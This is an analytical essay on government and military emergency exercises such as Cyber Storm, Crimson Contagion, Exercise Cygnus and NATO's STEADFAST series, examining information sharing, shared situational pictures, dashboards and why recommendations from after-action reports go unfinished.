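Hospitals and laboratories are used to reporting cases to the health authorities in a pandemic, but the first people to notice a cyberattack often work for private companies, which may prefer not to report it. This problem has come up repeatedly in the Cyber Storm exercises.

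The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran Cyber Storm V in March 2016, before CISA existed. More than 1,200 participants responded to a simulated attack on the systems that direct traffic and verify identities on the internet. DHS's *Cyber Storm V After Action Report* (2016) lists four obstacles to information sharing that "still exist": thresholds (how serious an incident must be before a company reports it), paths (whom the company should tell), speed (how fast the information moves) and liability (whether sharing it could expose the company to a lawsuit). Congress had passed a law giving companies some protection from such lawsuits only three months before the exercise, which was too soon to test the law's effect.

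A company has reasons to delay reporting an attack even if it is safe from lawsuits. Its first account may be wrong, and the news may alarm customers. An early report mostly helps other companies defend themselves, while the company that reports bears the embarrassment. But if it waits until it is sure of the facts, its warning may come too late to help anyone else.

A trap in the scenario shows how such a delay could do harm. Some of the malware permanently disabled an infected machine if players blocked its connections to the attackers. Blocking is a normal response to malicious traffic, so many players did it and made the damage worse. A warning from the first players to lose machines could have saved other players' machines if it arrived before they blocked the connections too. DHS drew a different but compatible lesson about weighing the risks of a response beforehand.

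The reports that players did send were often too vague to compare because they gave no numbers for the harm. If a hospital group and a retailer both report "serious disruption", nobody can tell which needs help first. "Forty of our 200 pharmacies cannot dispense" would be more useful, even as a rough estimate.

DHS also recorded improvements since Cyber Storm III in 2010. Participants in that exercise tested an interim national response plan and found it a sound framework, though its procedures and roles still needed work. By 2016 the organisations involved were significantly more capable and coordinated better and more often. Players better understood what DHS's cybersecurity centre did, and increasingly expected it to combine their reports and send the results back out. Health and retail companies, which were new to the series, saw the value of reporting through their industries' information-sharing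 centres, which collect reports from members and circulate warnings. But players in the 2016 exercise had no current, signed national plan to follow. The government issued Directive 41 and a new response plan later that year.

Companies shared information, but the bodies coordinating the response made little visible use of it. Officials and companies met during play in a Unified Coordination Group, which was supposed to synchronise the response. Its members were unsure of its status, and few came from health or retail, although those industries were a focus of the exercise. The group was useful for exchanging news, but evaluators heard little discussion of actions. It did not present or discuss possible solutions that the communications industry's information-sharing centre had provided, and participants left without knowing what would happen next. Companies expected decisions on limiting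 the damage to come from a separate body, the Cyber Response Group, but it never sent any official communication.

Participants therefore wanted these groups to consider options and assign actions, and the coordination group's members to have enough authority to do so. I think this should be a priority for any such group, because a company that shares its findings and hears nothing back has less reason to share them next time.

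As the series grew, its exercises continued to cover information sharing. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2022), more than 2,000 people practised their response plans in March 2022 and looked for opportunities to coordinate and share information. Assessing information sharing was an objective again in 2024. This is only weak evidence that sharing was still poor, since organisers may include the subject simply because they consider it important.

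### When the telephones depend on the power grid

Restoring power after a large blackout takes constant communication. Operators restart power stations and reconnect lines and customers in stages, keeping supply and demand in balance. Crews at substations have to tell the control room what they have done. Operators and crews rely on voice and data networks that also need electricity and can run on batteries and generators for only a limited time. The power and telecommunications companies therefore depend on each other to restore service.

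NERC designed GridEx VI, held in November 2021, for telecommunications companies to take part, though some had also joined earlier rounds. Utility Dive reported that grid operators had backup communications. But Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, stressed the need to understand "the minimum requirements needed at any given location" to restore power effectively. Knowing those requirements is more useful than knowing whether a backup exists. A satellite phone may be enough for a substation where a crew can operate the switches by hand, but not for a site that the control room can run only with live data.

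Four years later, according to SANS, one objective of GridEx VIII was to document the current state of communications technology and find where to strengthen its backup layers. The layers are primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A utility might use its internal telephone network first, then mobile phones, satellite phones and finally radio. The order matters as much as the equipment because two people who have lost contact need to try the same method next.

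ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that NERC recommended better communication processes between reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, so that they could keep coordinating in a large emergency. Reliability coordinators oversee the grid across wide regions, and the council brings together utility executives who deal with the federal government. If the two stop communicating, ministers and officials could be making decisions with executives who do not know the current condition of the grid.

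NERC also recommended that military bases and electricity companies reach a common understanding of how reliable a supply the bases' critical facilities need. They should exchange this information long before a blackout, because a utility that does not know which facilities depend on a line cannot give that line the right priority. During an emergency, it might be unable to reach anyone who knows.

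### Liaison officers and the cost of extra channels

Players in Crimson Contagion praised the liaison officers that agencies had placed in one another's operations centres. HHS's centre hosted representatives of the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, among others. The CDC's liaison in FEMA's centre could answer questions on the spot. Without a liaison, staff had to copy each question by hand between two incompatible systems and wait for a reply.

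A liaison can deal with several of the earlier problems. She knows which of her colleagues to ask, can explain what a term means to her own agency, and sits close enough that people notice if she hasn't replied. Participants wanted more liaisons in HHS's centre, including some from the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture, which players had confused when sending requests.

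Representatives who linked government with industry did similar work on the calls with healthcare companies. When Arizona asked about using refrigerated trailers to transport the dead, they offered to coordinate with the transport industry. They also offered to explain the available waivers to a medical centre that wanted to use expired respirators. The evidence that liaisons help is mostly participants' impressions, and nobody compared centres with and without them. People with the right knowledge are also hard to spare. HHS's team in FEMA's centre was too small to attend all the simultaneous meetings.

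Another call or mailbox takes staff time, and the people on a call are often the same people who would otherwise be answering requests. States found the CDC's two calls with health officials well structured and liked hearing how other states were handling the same problems. But only 12 states took part in the exercise. If each state speaks for five minutes, a call with 12 states takes an hour and a call with 50 takes more than four. Participants doubted that there would be time for such discussions in a real pandemic.

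Each extra address for requests also creates problems. An anxious sender may copy a request to more offices, and each recipient is then more likely to assume that someone else is dealing with it. If two offices answer, their answers may differ. With 12 states and 19 federal bodies there are 228 possible pairs of sender and recipient, and with 50 states there would be 950. Giving each state a single contact greatly reduces that number, but the contact can become a bottleneck, as the regional coordinators feared. The contact therefore needs enough staff, and enough standing to press other offices for an answer.

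Backup channels avoid most of these problems because people use them in an agreed order, moving to the next when one fails. Channels that run side by side need constant attention, since an important message could arrive on any of them. Agencies can sometimes improve communication without adding channels. In Crimson Contagion, the head of FEMA's operations centre suggested moving its morning briefing to after HHS's 8 a.m. call, which gave staff a chance to adjust the day's plans to what they had just heard.

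## Situational awareness: how a shared picture forms and breaks

Even if every message reaches the right desk, someone still has to turn hundreds of them into an account a minister can act on. Emergency managers call this a common operating picture, one current account of the situation that all responding organisations share.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In the block of flats, the caretaker perceives water running towards the electrical cupboard. He understands the danger if he knows the cupboard supplies the lift. He is projecting if he also realises the lift may soon stop with someone inside.

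People can fail at any of these levels. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, a study of medical incident reports, sets out Endsley's list of possible errors. At the first level, the data may be unavailable or hard to detect, or nobody may be watching them. At the second, someone has the facts but interprets them with the wrong mental model, or relies too heavily on default values. Third-level errors include assuming that a current trend will continue. More data usually helps only with first-level errors.

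Crimson Contagion tested the third level only in part, because its scenario gave players a forecast of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. They still had to judge how the pandemic would affect particular places, and the dispute over one state's ventilators shows that two organisations could disagree about that.

### From an event to a briefing

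To build a common operating picture, staff collect reports, check them, merge them with reports from elsewhere, and then brief the leaders, who decide what to do.

It helps to start with the decisions leaders will face and work back to the information they need. During Crimson Contagion, federal staff listed the main decisions, on matters such as national declarations, legal waivers and keeping the government running, and wrote down what leaders would need to know for each. HHS counted this session among the exercise's successes. The method is sound because it gives staff a reason to leave out figures that would not affect any decision.

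Each step takes time. Report lag is the time between an event and its appearance in the picture that decision-makers use, so it is the sum of the delays in collection, checking, merging and briefing. Suppose that a hospital fills its last intensive-care bed at 9 a.m. on a Monday:

| Step | What happens | Finished | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The hospital enters the change in its midday return | Monday, noon | 3 hours |
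| Checking | A state official rings the hospital to confirm it | Monday, 2 p.m. | 2 hours |
| Merging | Federal staff add it to the national figures | Monday, 6 p.m. | 4 hours |
| Briefing | Senior leaders receive the morning brief | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | 14 hours |

The report lag is 23 hours, not counting the time the leaders take to decide. Software that merged the figures instantly would save federal staff four hours of work but would not shorten the lag, because the news would still wait for the 8 a.m. brief. Anyone trying to reduce report lag should therefore first find out where reports wait longest.

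In Crimson Contagion, incompatible systems at HHS and FEMA slowed the merging of information. HHS used a portal built on Microsoft's SharePoint, and FEMA used a program called WebEOC. When a question for the health team in FEMA's operations centre arrived through WebEOC, the team typed it into the HHS portal, watched the portal for an answer and typed the answer back into WebEOC. HHS staff elsewhere could not help with the backlog because they had no access to WebEOC. Players suggested giving some of these staff access and training, and placing a FEMA representative in HHS's centre to handle the transfers, but they did not try the second idea during the exercise. For the longer term, they wanted the two systems to share information automatically.

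Automatic transfer would help, but in a real pandemic the time between briefs might matter more. HHS noted that staff might write the brief for senior leaders only every 72 hours, or once a week. If news arrives at a steady rate, the average item would wait 36 hours for a 72-hour brief and three and a half days for a weekly one. Leaders in a pandemic may be able to tolerate that delay, especially if urgent news reaches them by telephone, but an emergency that lasts only an afternoon would be over before the first brief.

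Checking causes delay too, some of it avoidable. Players in Cyber Storm IX, including intelligence officials, agreed that discussions about how to label sensitive information took too long. According to CISA, much of the material was already public or had come from private companies. Companies also delayed reporting incidents while they consulted lawyers and senior managers.

One idea from Cyber Storm IX was to report in two stages. The victim would quickly send a short first report to one lead agency and then, with more time to verify the details, send fuller reports to other agencies. Participants also wanted the government to release technical warnings as they became available, without waiting for a full-length report. Under either approach, more of the early information will be wrong, so recipients need to know which parts nobody has checked yet.

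Some information in a shared picture can also be older than the rest. A national map might combine this morning's hospital admissions with last week's ventilator numbers. Each figure could be correct for its own date, but the map could still show a situation that never existed. If the map gave the time of each observation as well as its own publication time, readers could at least see the problem.

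### When information is missing

At the time of Crimson Contagion, FEMA grouped essential services into seven "community lifelines", such as energy, transportation, and health and medical care. Federal planners told states before the exercise to expect questions about all seven, but during it most states received few or no questions about anything outside health. The form that HHS sent to its regional coordinators covered hospitals, shelters, patient movement and similar topics, with one field for miscellaneous issues.

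This gap is dangerous because it is easy to overlook. A blank map of power failures may mean that the power is on everywhere or that nobody asked. A form with separate answers for "no problem" and "no report" would let the reader tell the difference. States suggested a single form covering every lifeline and everything needed for the national brief.

HHS also asked some states for information they did not have, including a real-time count of ventilators in use. The states did not track this number and had not known that anyone would ask for it, and it would have been hard to produce because it changes constantly. HHS recommended telling states before an emergency what information they will be asked for. They could then arrange to collect it or explain that they can't.

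Sometimes the information existed but nobody could see all of it. Tracking medical supplies separately, for example, made it hard to see everything that was available. The regional coordinators did not know when new maps and projections would appear on HHS's portal or where to find them there.

Cyber Storm IX had a similar problem with cloud computing. Many customers were surprised that their cloud provider could see little of the activity inside their accounts. A customer who expects the provider to notice an intrusion may not look for one, even though the provider may be unable to see it. Some organisations had still not discovered their cloud-related incident when the three days of play ended. CISA could not have shortened their report lag by changing its own reporting system.

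### When information conflicts

During Crimson Contagion, the White House received two different briefs on the simulated pandemic. Senior officials had agreed beforehand that HHS would produce the government's brief for the National Security Council in coordination with FEMA, and they confirmed this at the seminar in May. On the first day of play, HHS sent its brief, using a template prepared for the purpose. On the second day, whose official theme was situational awareness and reporting, FEMA also sent a brief, using its normal disaster template and distribution list. Some of the information differed from HHS's. Senior officials did not know which brief to use for their decisions or which agency was responsible for writing it.

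FEMA's staff seem to have done what they do in every hurricane. The officials had agreed on a new arrangement, but the old template and distribution list were still in place. HHS and FEMA later acknowledged that FEMA might have to change its lists. When officials make an agreement like this, someone probably needs to find the routines it is meant to replace and switch them off.

HHS recommended a single national brief, which would settle who writes it but not which figures are right. When two agencies give different numbers, someone has to find out whether they used different sources, dates or definitions. If the disagreement remains, the brief should report it so that leaders don't mistake a disputed figure for a certain one.

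Definitions caused trouble throughout the exercise. The inconsistent vaccine terms confused conversations, and they also affected totals, because staff cannot add up figures that count different things. If one state reports 40,000 doses in "the stockpile", meaning its own store, and another reports 60,000, meaning its share of the federal stockpile, the total of 100,000 describes neither stockpile. The unapproved changes to CDC data could likewise have left two offices with different figures that both appeared to come from the CDC. HHS suggested a review process for maps and reports that other agencies build on CDC data.

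NATO has had comparable problems in its recent exercises. JALLC's *Exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026), a factsheet from the alliance's lessons-learned centre, lists recommendations on the terminology that air staff used. JALLC's *Analysis of Lessons from Exercises STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025 and STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026) includes situational awareness across the theatre among the areas that need more work. Both documents are evidence that such problems occur in military headquarters too, but they are short public summaries of classified reports and contain little about the causes.

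De Martin (2026), in *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability*, describes the staff who analyse civilian conditions for NATO commanders, drawing on three recent exercises at different levels of command. In one, three brigades reported to their division in three different formats. At NATO's strategic headquarters, staff used colour-coded severity scales without objective criteria for when a situation should move from one colour to the next.

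Cyber Storm IX also produced a disagreement over colours. CISA and its partner agencies scored the simulated attack as "High", or orange. When CISA briefed the Cyber Response Group, the White House's interagency committee on cyber incidents, the committee said that an attack of this size should realistically be "Severe", or red. Missing information may have played a part, because some important agencies had been too short of staff to contribute to the score. But the committee's objection was about how to weigh the size of the attack, a question at Endsley's second level. More reports would not have settled that question, though a written threshold might have, such as a number of affected sectors or states above which an attack counts as red.

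### When there is too much information

The first Cyber Storm, held in February 2006, involved more than 100 organisations at over 60 sites in five countries. In the scenario, activists attacked energy, transport and computer systems at the same time and fed misleading stories to the media. US-CERT, then the federal government's computer emergency team, collected reports from agencies and companies and passed on what others needed. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006), US-CERT was inundated with emails and information throughout the exercise.

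A coordination group of senior officials from across the government was supposed to assess the attacks, but it had too few technical experts to make sense of the reports, so it turned to US-CERT for the analysis. US-CERT did this well, but it then had less capacity to run the clearinghouse at the height of the attacks. There was too much information for it to coordinate and do deeper technical analysis at the same time.

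Overload makes reports late as well as hard to read. If 60 reports arrive each hour and the analysts can read 40, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After five hours there are 100 unread reports, and if the analysts read them in order, a new one will wait two and a half hours, however important it is. The delay keeps growing for as long as reports arrive at that rate.

The organisers sent more than 700 injects by email and telephone, while the players sent one another thousands of messages. Some of these messages were useful, but players also received several alerts about the same issue, which made it harder to agree on a response. Most players could not easily identify an accurate, up-to-date source of information. At other times they had too little information.

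Players had so many reports to handle that they mostly treated the attacks as separate incidents, although the attackers had planned them as one campaign. The department gave an example of how players could make the connection. A state's information security chief was worried about a break-in to a medical database and failures in several state services. He learned from the states' information-sharing centre that six other states had similar problems, which he could not have learned from more reports from his own state. The governor then opened the state's emergency operations centre.

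The department concluded that responders needed a quick way to sort reports by urgency. Merging duplicates before circulating them would also help, as would assigning different people to look for connections and to answer messages. The fixes for missing information are almost the opposite. Asking every organisation for more frequent updates may fill a gap when few reports are coming in, but it would have made US-CERT's overload worse.

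NATO's analysts were also short of time. De Martin found that they received plenty of reports but did little to verify the sources. NATO's method calls for structured analytic techniques, which are formal ways of testing an explanation against its alternatives. Two of the eight analysts at the strategic level tried these, and only informally. Nobody used them in the exercise at the operational level, one step down. One participant said that "an 80% correct solution is better than no solution". Most of the analysis at the operational headquarters depended on one experienced person, which was much the same weakness as in the American arrangement in 2006.

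De Martin proposes a shorter drill for busy periods, in which analysts would write down their assumptions, consider one alternative explanation and state how confident they are. This seems sensible, but the exercises did not test it. Her evidence is also thin, consisting of 28 survey responses, 36 interviews and direct observation. The centre that published her report had developed the method she was assessing, so it had a reason to call the method sound, as the report does. That same interest makes the report's admission that staff hardly use the method more credible.

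### Would one shared dashboard solve the problem?

Players have often asked for a single source of information. Players in 2006 thought it would give everyone a common basis for the response. Players in Cyber Storm IX suggested one portal for reporting incidents and a database where trusted people from government and industry could see information about a major attack in real time.

The case for a single shared reporting system is fairly strong. A state whose tax, health and transport departments all suffer a cyberattack may have to report to the Treasury, HHS, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Transportation. With one portal, it could report once and let the federal government distribute the information. In Crimson Contagion, a shared system would have ended the retyping between HHS and FEMA, and leaders could have seen current figures without waiting for a briefing.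 A shared view also helps organisations that are not yet in trouble. Some participants in Cyber Storm IX adjusted their response after learning what was happening to others.

A dashboard would help much less with the other failures. It cannot display an intrusion that nobody has discovered or a ventilator count that nobody keeps. Officials could look at the same screen and still disagree about whether an attack is orange or red. Unless someone sorts the reports, a screen that shows everything to everyone may also overload every participant, as happened to US-CERT.

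NATO's experience with the data platform MAVEN suggests that buying software is easier than getting staff to use it well. Commanders hoped to use MAVEN for analysis, but De Martin found that staff mainly used it for presentations. Some could not get access, many had too little training, and the data going in were poorly structured. One participant compared it to "having a Ferrari but no driving licence". At the operational headquarters, staff used MAVEN alongside email and OneNote, so it became one more place to look for information.

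A less ambitious option is to connect the existing systems and place liaison officers in each headquarters. In 2025, NATO's strategic headquarters exercised alongside the US military's European Command for the first time. JALLC's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025* (2025) reports that the two worked well together through liaison staff, and that the software for transferring data between NATO members worked but could be improved. JALLC recommended writing some of the undocumented working practices into NATO directives.

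The main danger of one shared picture is that everyone can be wrong at once. Suppose a hospital reports 500 free beds when it means 50. If the state, FEMA and HHS keep separate counts, one of them may notice that the figures disagree. If all three read the same dashboard, they will agree, and their agreement may look like confirmation. If each agency independently had a 10 per cent chance of getting a figure wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a thousand, compared with one time in ten if they all copied it from a single source with the same error rate.

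The second White House brief confused people, but its conflict with the first also alerted them to differences that a single brief could have hidden. A dashboard error might be more like the faulty document that HHS's information centre sent to healthcare companies, which spread a single mistake to many recipients with official backing. Attackers could also cause such an error deliberately by submitting false reports, much as the fictional activists of 2006 planted stories in the media.

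Automated summaries could make errors harder to notice. At STEADFAST DUEL 2025, NATO tried a command-and-control system that used large language models, partly to learn how such technology might improve situational awareness (Joint Warfare Centre, *Integration in Motion*). One of De Martin's interviewees called AI a "risk amplifier" when people feed it bad sources and then trust the output as objective. Readers are unlikely to catch the hospital's mistake in a fluent summary that leaves out where each figure came from.

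None of these exercises compared teams with and without a shared dashboard, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A dashboard would probably be worth having if each item showed its source, when it was observed and whether anyone had checked it. Corrections should go to everyone who saw the original figure, because someone may already have acted on it. A second team should track the few numbers on which the gravest decisions depend, using separate sources. This takes staff time and will sometimes produce conflicting figures, so leaders should decide beforehand who will investigate the difference and which figure to use in the meantime.

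## Why the same findings return

After-action reports often recommend fixes that nobody finishes, so later exercises find the same faults. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept raising the same issues, including testing, contact tracing, border controls and spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

NATO's *IBAN Follow Up Performance Audit Report on the Lessons Learned Process* (2025) distinguishes a "lesson identified" from a "lesson learned". Staff have a "lesson identified" once they have found the cause of a problem, a remedy and the authority that could order it. It becomes a "lesson learned" only when someone has approved the remedy and put it into effect.

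A finding can fail to lead to a fix in several ways. Suppose the residents of the block of flats meet a week after the burst pipe and agree that somebody must have permission to shut off the water. The minutes record a need to "clarify arrangements for the stopcock", which gives nobody a job. Even if they named the managing agent, he might have no money for a new valve, leave the firm in the spring, or spend the next three months dealing with a broken lift. Tenants who missed the meeting may never see the minutes, so they can't chase him. Or he might write a one-page procedure and mark the item as done without discovering that the caretaker's key doesn't fit.

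Real reports often have the wording problem. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) reviewed 91 reports on real emergencies, mostly by American health departments. Many of the recommendations were too generic to turn into actions. One agency wanted to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not say what the plan would contain. Almost any document would satisfy that recommendation, so nobody could show that the agency had not carried it out. Many reports also lacked specific examples and any analysis of root causes.

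### What happened to the 22 Cygnus recommendations

Exercise Cygnus is unusually well documented because the inquiry could compel departments to hand over their papers. The exercise produced 22 recommendations under four headings, and two of those headings (a concept of operations and emergency legislation) concerned authority. The government accepted all 22 recommendations.

Ministers, including the Prime Minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza at a committee meeting in February 2017. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's plans and capabilities would not cope with a severe pandemic. The ministers agreed to consider asking people outside essential services to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. They also asked for a Pandemic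 Flu Readiness Board, which officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department co-chaired. The board's outline work plan, ready by April, included none of the ministers' three ideas.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | Exercise Cygnus takes place |
| February 2017 | The ministerial committee discusses pandemic influenza, then never meets again |
| March 2017 | The Readiness Board begins, with a deadline of early 2018 for all its work |
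| April 2018 | Two ministers write that "a lot has been achieved" and promise another update in early 2019 |
| November 2018 | The board meets, then not again for a year |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets for the first time since November 2019 |
| June 2020 | A progress table shows 14 of the 22 recommendations as incomplete |
| November 2020 | The health department says that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward" |

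By January 2020 the board had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on managing excess deaths, but it had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care or reviewing the 2011 influenza strategy. Hallett gives no UK total of unfinished items for that month, but it was probably at least 14, since items are rarely reopened once finished.

Scotland, which had its own board, had not completed 8 of the 22 recommendations when the pandemic struck. The Welsh board seems to have delayed other improvements while it waited for the UK board to finish updating the 2011 strategy.

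DHSC's November 2020 statement does not strictly contradict the inquiry's count, because a department can "take forward" an action by starting it or writing it into a plan. But the public would probably have understood the statement to mean that the work was done, when most of it was not.

Several witnesses told the inquiry that more urgent work had taken priority. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had warned in August 2017 that the health department was not committing enough resources to the programme. Operation Yellowhammer, the preparation for a no-deal exit from the European Union, then drew staff away. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer also helped with Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy and knew more about its supply chains. These benefits were real,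 but they did not include a plan for social care. The board had also missed its original deadline before the work on Yellowhammer increased in late 2018, and Hallett concluded that it would have been late even without Yellowhammer.

Interruptions like this are normal. Roger Hargreaves, a Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the department to rearrange its priorities, or more than two a year. A programme of repairs that advances only in quiet periods will probably never finish.

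The ministers in charge changed too. The board reported to ministers through the health secretary and the Minister for the Cabinet Office. Jeremy Hunt and David Lidington, who held those posts in April 2018 and signed the update, had both left them by the end of July 2019. By February 2020 the Cabinet Office post had its third holder in just over two years. Matt Hancock, who succeeded Hunt in July 2018, told the inquiry that he found the board reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen", but four months after he took office it stopped meeting for a year.

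Few people outside central government were in a position to complain. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, got the Cygnus report only because another body brought legal proceedings in 2020. It did not learn about Exercise Alice, an earlier exercise on a different kind of disease, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

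Private care home providers could not learn from the Cygnus report either. One of its lessons concerned how much support social care would have to provide if hospitals moved patients into care homes to free up beds. The providers were well placed to say whether they could take those patients, but they did not know the question had been raised.

### Findings that belong to nobody

Coordination failures are especially likely to go unrepaired, because each organisation involved can reasonably think that the repair is someone else's job.

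NATO has had this difficulty with the roughly 75 military exercises it organises each year. In 2016 the International Board of Auditors for NATO made seven recommendations on how the commands should learn from exercises. In a follow-up report, completed in April 2023 but not released by NATO until two years later, the auditors rated none of the seven as fully addressed. They found progress on four and only limited progress on the other three, meaning that the commands had acted but achieved little.

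One of those three was to make a single party responsible for following up the lessons of each exercise. The auditors regarded the lack of such a party as one of the main obstacles to everything else. If a headquarters finds a problem that only another headquarters can fix, it sends a signed letter to the other's chief of staff. The recipient can approve the remedy and assign someone to carry it out, or it can "note" the letter without having to act.

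In December 2021, NATO's lessons-learned centre reported that 1,309 observations in the alliance's lessons database had not progressed for over a year. Some probably didn't need to, since exercises generate many duplicate and irrelevant observations. But no central authority was responsible for deciding which ones mattered, and some staff handled lessons on top of their main jobs.

The audit also shows an encouraging rise in the share of lessons recorded as learned. Of 142 lessons identified in major exercises in 2013 and 2014, the database listed only 3 as learned, or 2 per cent. For a selection of exercises in 2019 and 2020, it listed 85 of 152, or 56 per cent. Between those periods, the commands had made one database the standard place for lessons and begun reporting on them to senior officers every year.

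It is hard to say how much of this improvement took place outside the database. The two figures come from different reviewers and different exercises, and a lesson counts as learned when the responsible headquarters marks it as learned. NATO's procedure allows a check that the remedy works but does not require one. In a 2021 exercise, staff still duplicated work by hand because their information tools did not connect, a problem the auditors had raised in 2016.

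The commands agreed with the audit and later cited changes they had made, including a revised directive on exercises. In March 2025, nine years after the original recommendations, the NATO board that oversees resources was still asking the commands to finish the remaining three.

### Do the findings really recur?

Unfinished repairs are a plausible reason for repeated findings, but few researchers have measured how often findings repeat. Savoia and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts in their analysis of a federal repository, mentioned earlier. They used 55 reports on the 2009–10 influenza pandemic and 36 on Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. They focused on three capabilities: warning the public, sharing information and running an emergency operations centre. Two reviewers independently sorted the statements about problems into themes and settled disagreements by discussion.

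The hurricane reports contained almost nothing about warning the public, but the reviewers could compare the two kinds of emergency on the other capabilities:

| Problem | Pandemic reports | Hurricane reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Running an operations centre* | | |
| Confusion about roles and responsibilities | 31 of 119 statements (26%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Unfamiliarity with the standard command system | 16 of 119 (13%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
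| Difficulty compiling and using situation reports | 19 of 119 (16%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| *Sharing information* | | |
| Difficulty communicating with outside partners | 23 of 58 (40%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Difficulty keeping track of information | 13 of 58 (22%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the difference on outside partners came close and the hurricane numbers are small. Broadly the same problems came up in two very different kinds of emergency.

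The percentages are shares of statements, so they do not measure how many agencies had each problem. One long, candid report could supply a dozen statements. The study also did not follow any agency over time. The table would look the same whether 30 health departments were each confused about roles once or a few departments were confused repeatedly. The study therefore shows that these problems are common, but not that agencies failed to learn. Hallett's finding about British exercises is better evidence of a failure to learn because it concerns the same governments over 13 years, but it rests on her reading of the documents rather than a count.

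The same findings may recur partly because of the way people write reports. Among the reports that covered at least one of the three capabilities, 67 per cent organised their text by capability, and about 80 per cent of those followed the same federal list. An author with a heading for communication will probably find something to put under it. The reviewers' choice of capabilities also ensured that most of the problems they found would concern communication or coordination.

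This explanation is only partial, because a heading does not require anyone to write that staff were confused about their jobs. Authors were also evidently willing to leave out a standard topic, since more than 90 per cent of the hurricane reports had no observations on warning the public.

The same findings may also return while players improve, because exercises get harder or bring in new players. Players in Cyber Storm V still met obstacles to sharing information despite progress since 2010, but some of them were new to the series, and newcomers make mistakes that experienced players have stopped making. Savoia and colleagues advise planners to build the most common problems into future exercises. This is good advice, but planners who follow it will probably record more findings about those problems even while performance improves.

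Repeating the same task against the same standard would help separate these explanations. Suppose players take 40 minutes in one exercise to reach the person who can approve a school closure, and 10 minutes in the next. An evaluator might write "communication needs improvement" both times, and the progress would then show only in the recorded times.

The figures on Cygnus and NATO count unfinished work, not repeated complaints, so neither rival explanation can account for them. The evidence that organisations leave fixes unfinished is therefore strong, but it is much less clear how many repeated findings this explains.

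### Pegasus and the promise to publish

Hallett also recommended deadlines for following up any civil emergency exercise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* states that governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The plan should list specific steps and who will take each one. Governments should also keep all reports, action plans and guidance in a single online archive.

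In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the government agreed to publish the findings of its largest national exercises, with the same exception for security, but did not accept Hallett's timetable. It said publication might take up to 12 months. Officials were still working out how to build the archive. The government also proposed more frequent exercises than Hallett had asked for, with a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, though not necessarily on pandemics.

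Pegasus was the first big test of the new approach. Its third day of play was 30 October 2025, so by the inquiry's timetable a report was due at the end of January 2026 and an action plan at the end of April. The government decided instead to wait for the recovery phase, planned for summer 2026. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), the health minister Ashley Dalton said one report would cover all four phases. The government later promised the report for winter 2026. By early December, 13 months after the third day of play, it had not appeared, though it was not yet late by the government's own schedule.

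Although it was reasonable to wait for the last phase before producing a complete report, this did not justify holding back everything learned in the first three, because officials had usable findings within months. Early findings from Pegasus "directly informed" the pandemic strategy of March 2026, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell which parts of the strategy respond to failures in Pegasus, or whether some failures have had no response. The strategy did replace the 2011 influenza strategy, whose review was part of the unfinished work after Cygnus, but that took more than nine years.

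Some feedback from Exercise Solaris, a tabletop held to help prepare for Pegasus, is public. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that 17 local resilience forums gave feedback that mentioned "inconsistent guidance" and "resource challenges". Players in Cygnus had complained about contradictory plans and a lack of capacity nine years earlier. But Solaris was a discussion, and its feedback went into the design of Pegasus, so it does not show what happened in Pegasus itself.

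*Are we ready?*, published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in November 2026, suggests that the wider problem persists. It describes dozens of resilience committees, strategies and plans, most of which "don't link up with the others". Hallett had called the system labyrinthine two years earlier. The committee also considered war, cyberattacks and food shortages, a broader standard than hers, so pandemic planning may have improved despite its criticism.

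### Getting more repairs finished

Naming an owner for each repair helps, but the owner also needs enough power and money to finish it. When the failure is between two departments, the owner usually has to be senior to both or have the backing of the centre of government. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had owners in two departments and direct access to ministers, but it still ran short of staff.

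It might also help to accept fewer recommendations. The government could agree to all 22 from Cygnus without giving anything up at the time, and nobody ever had to choose between them. A government that accepted ten, each with a budget and a deadline, and publicly rejected the rest might get more done. Councils and care homes would then at least know which problems they had to handle themselves.

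Hallett cautiously suggests that publishing the results of exercises more widely might have prompted outsiders to respond. This is hard to test, but the Local Government Association's experience supports her, since its chief executive named something it would have done differently. The drawback is the loss of candour discussed earlier. A government could limit that loss by publishing the list of repairs, with owners and dates, while withholding the account of who made which mistake.

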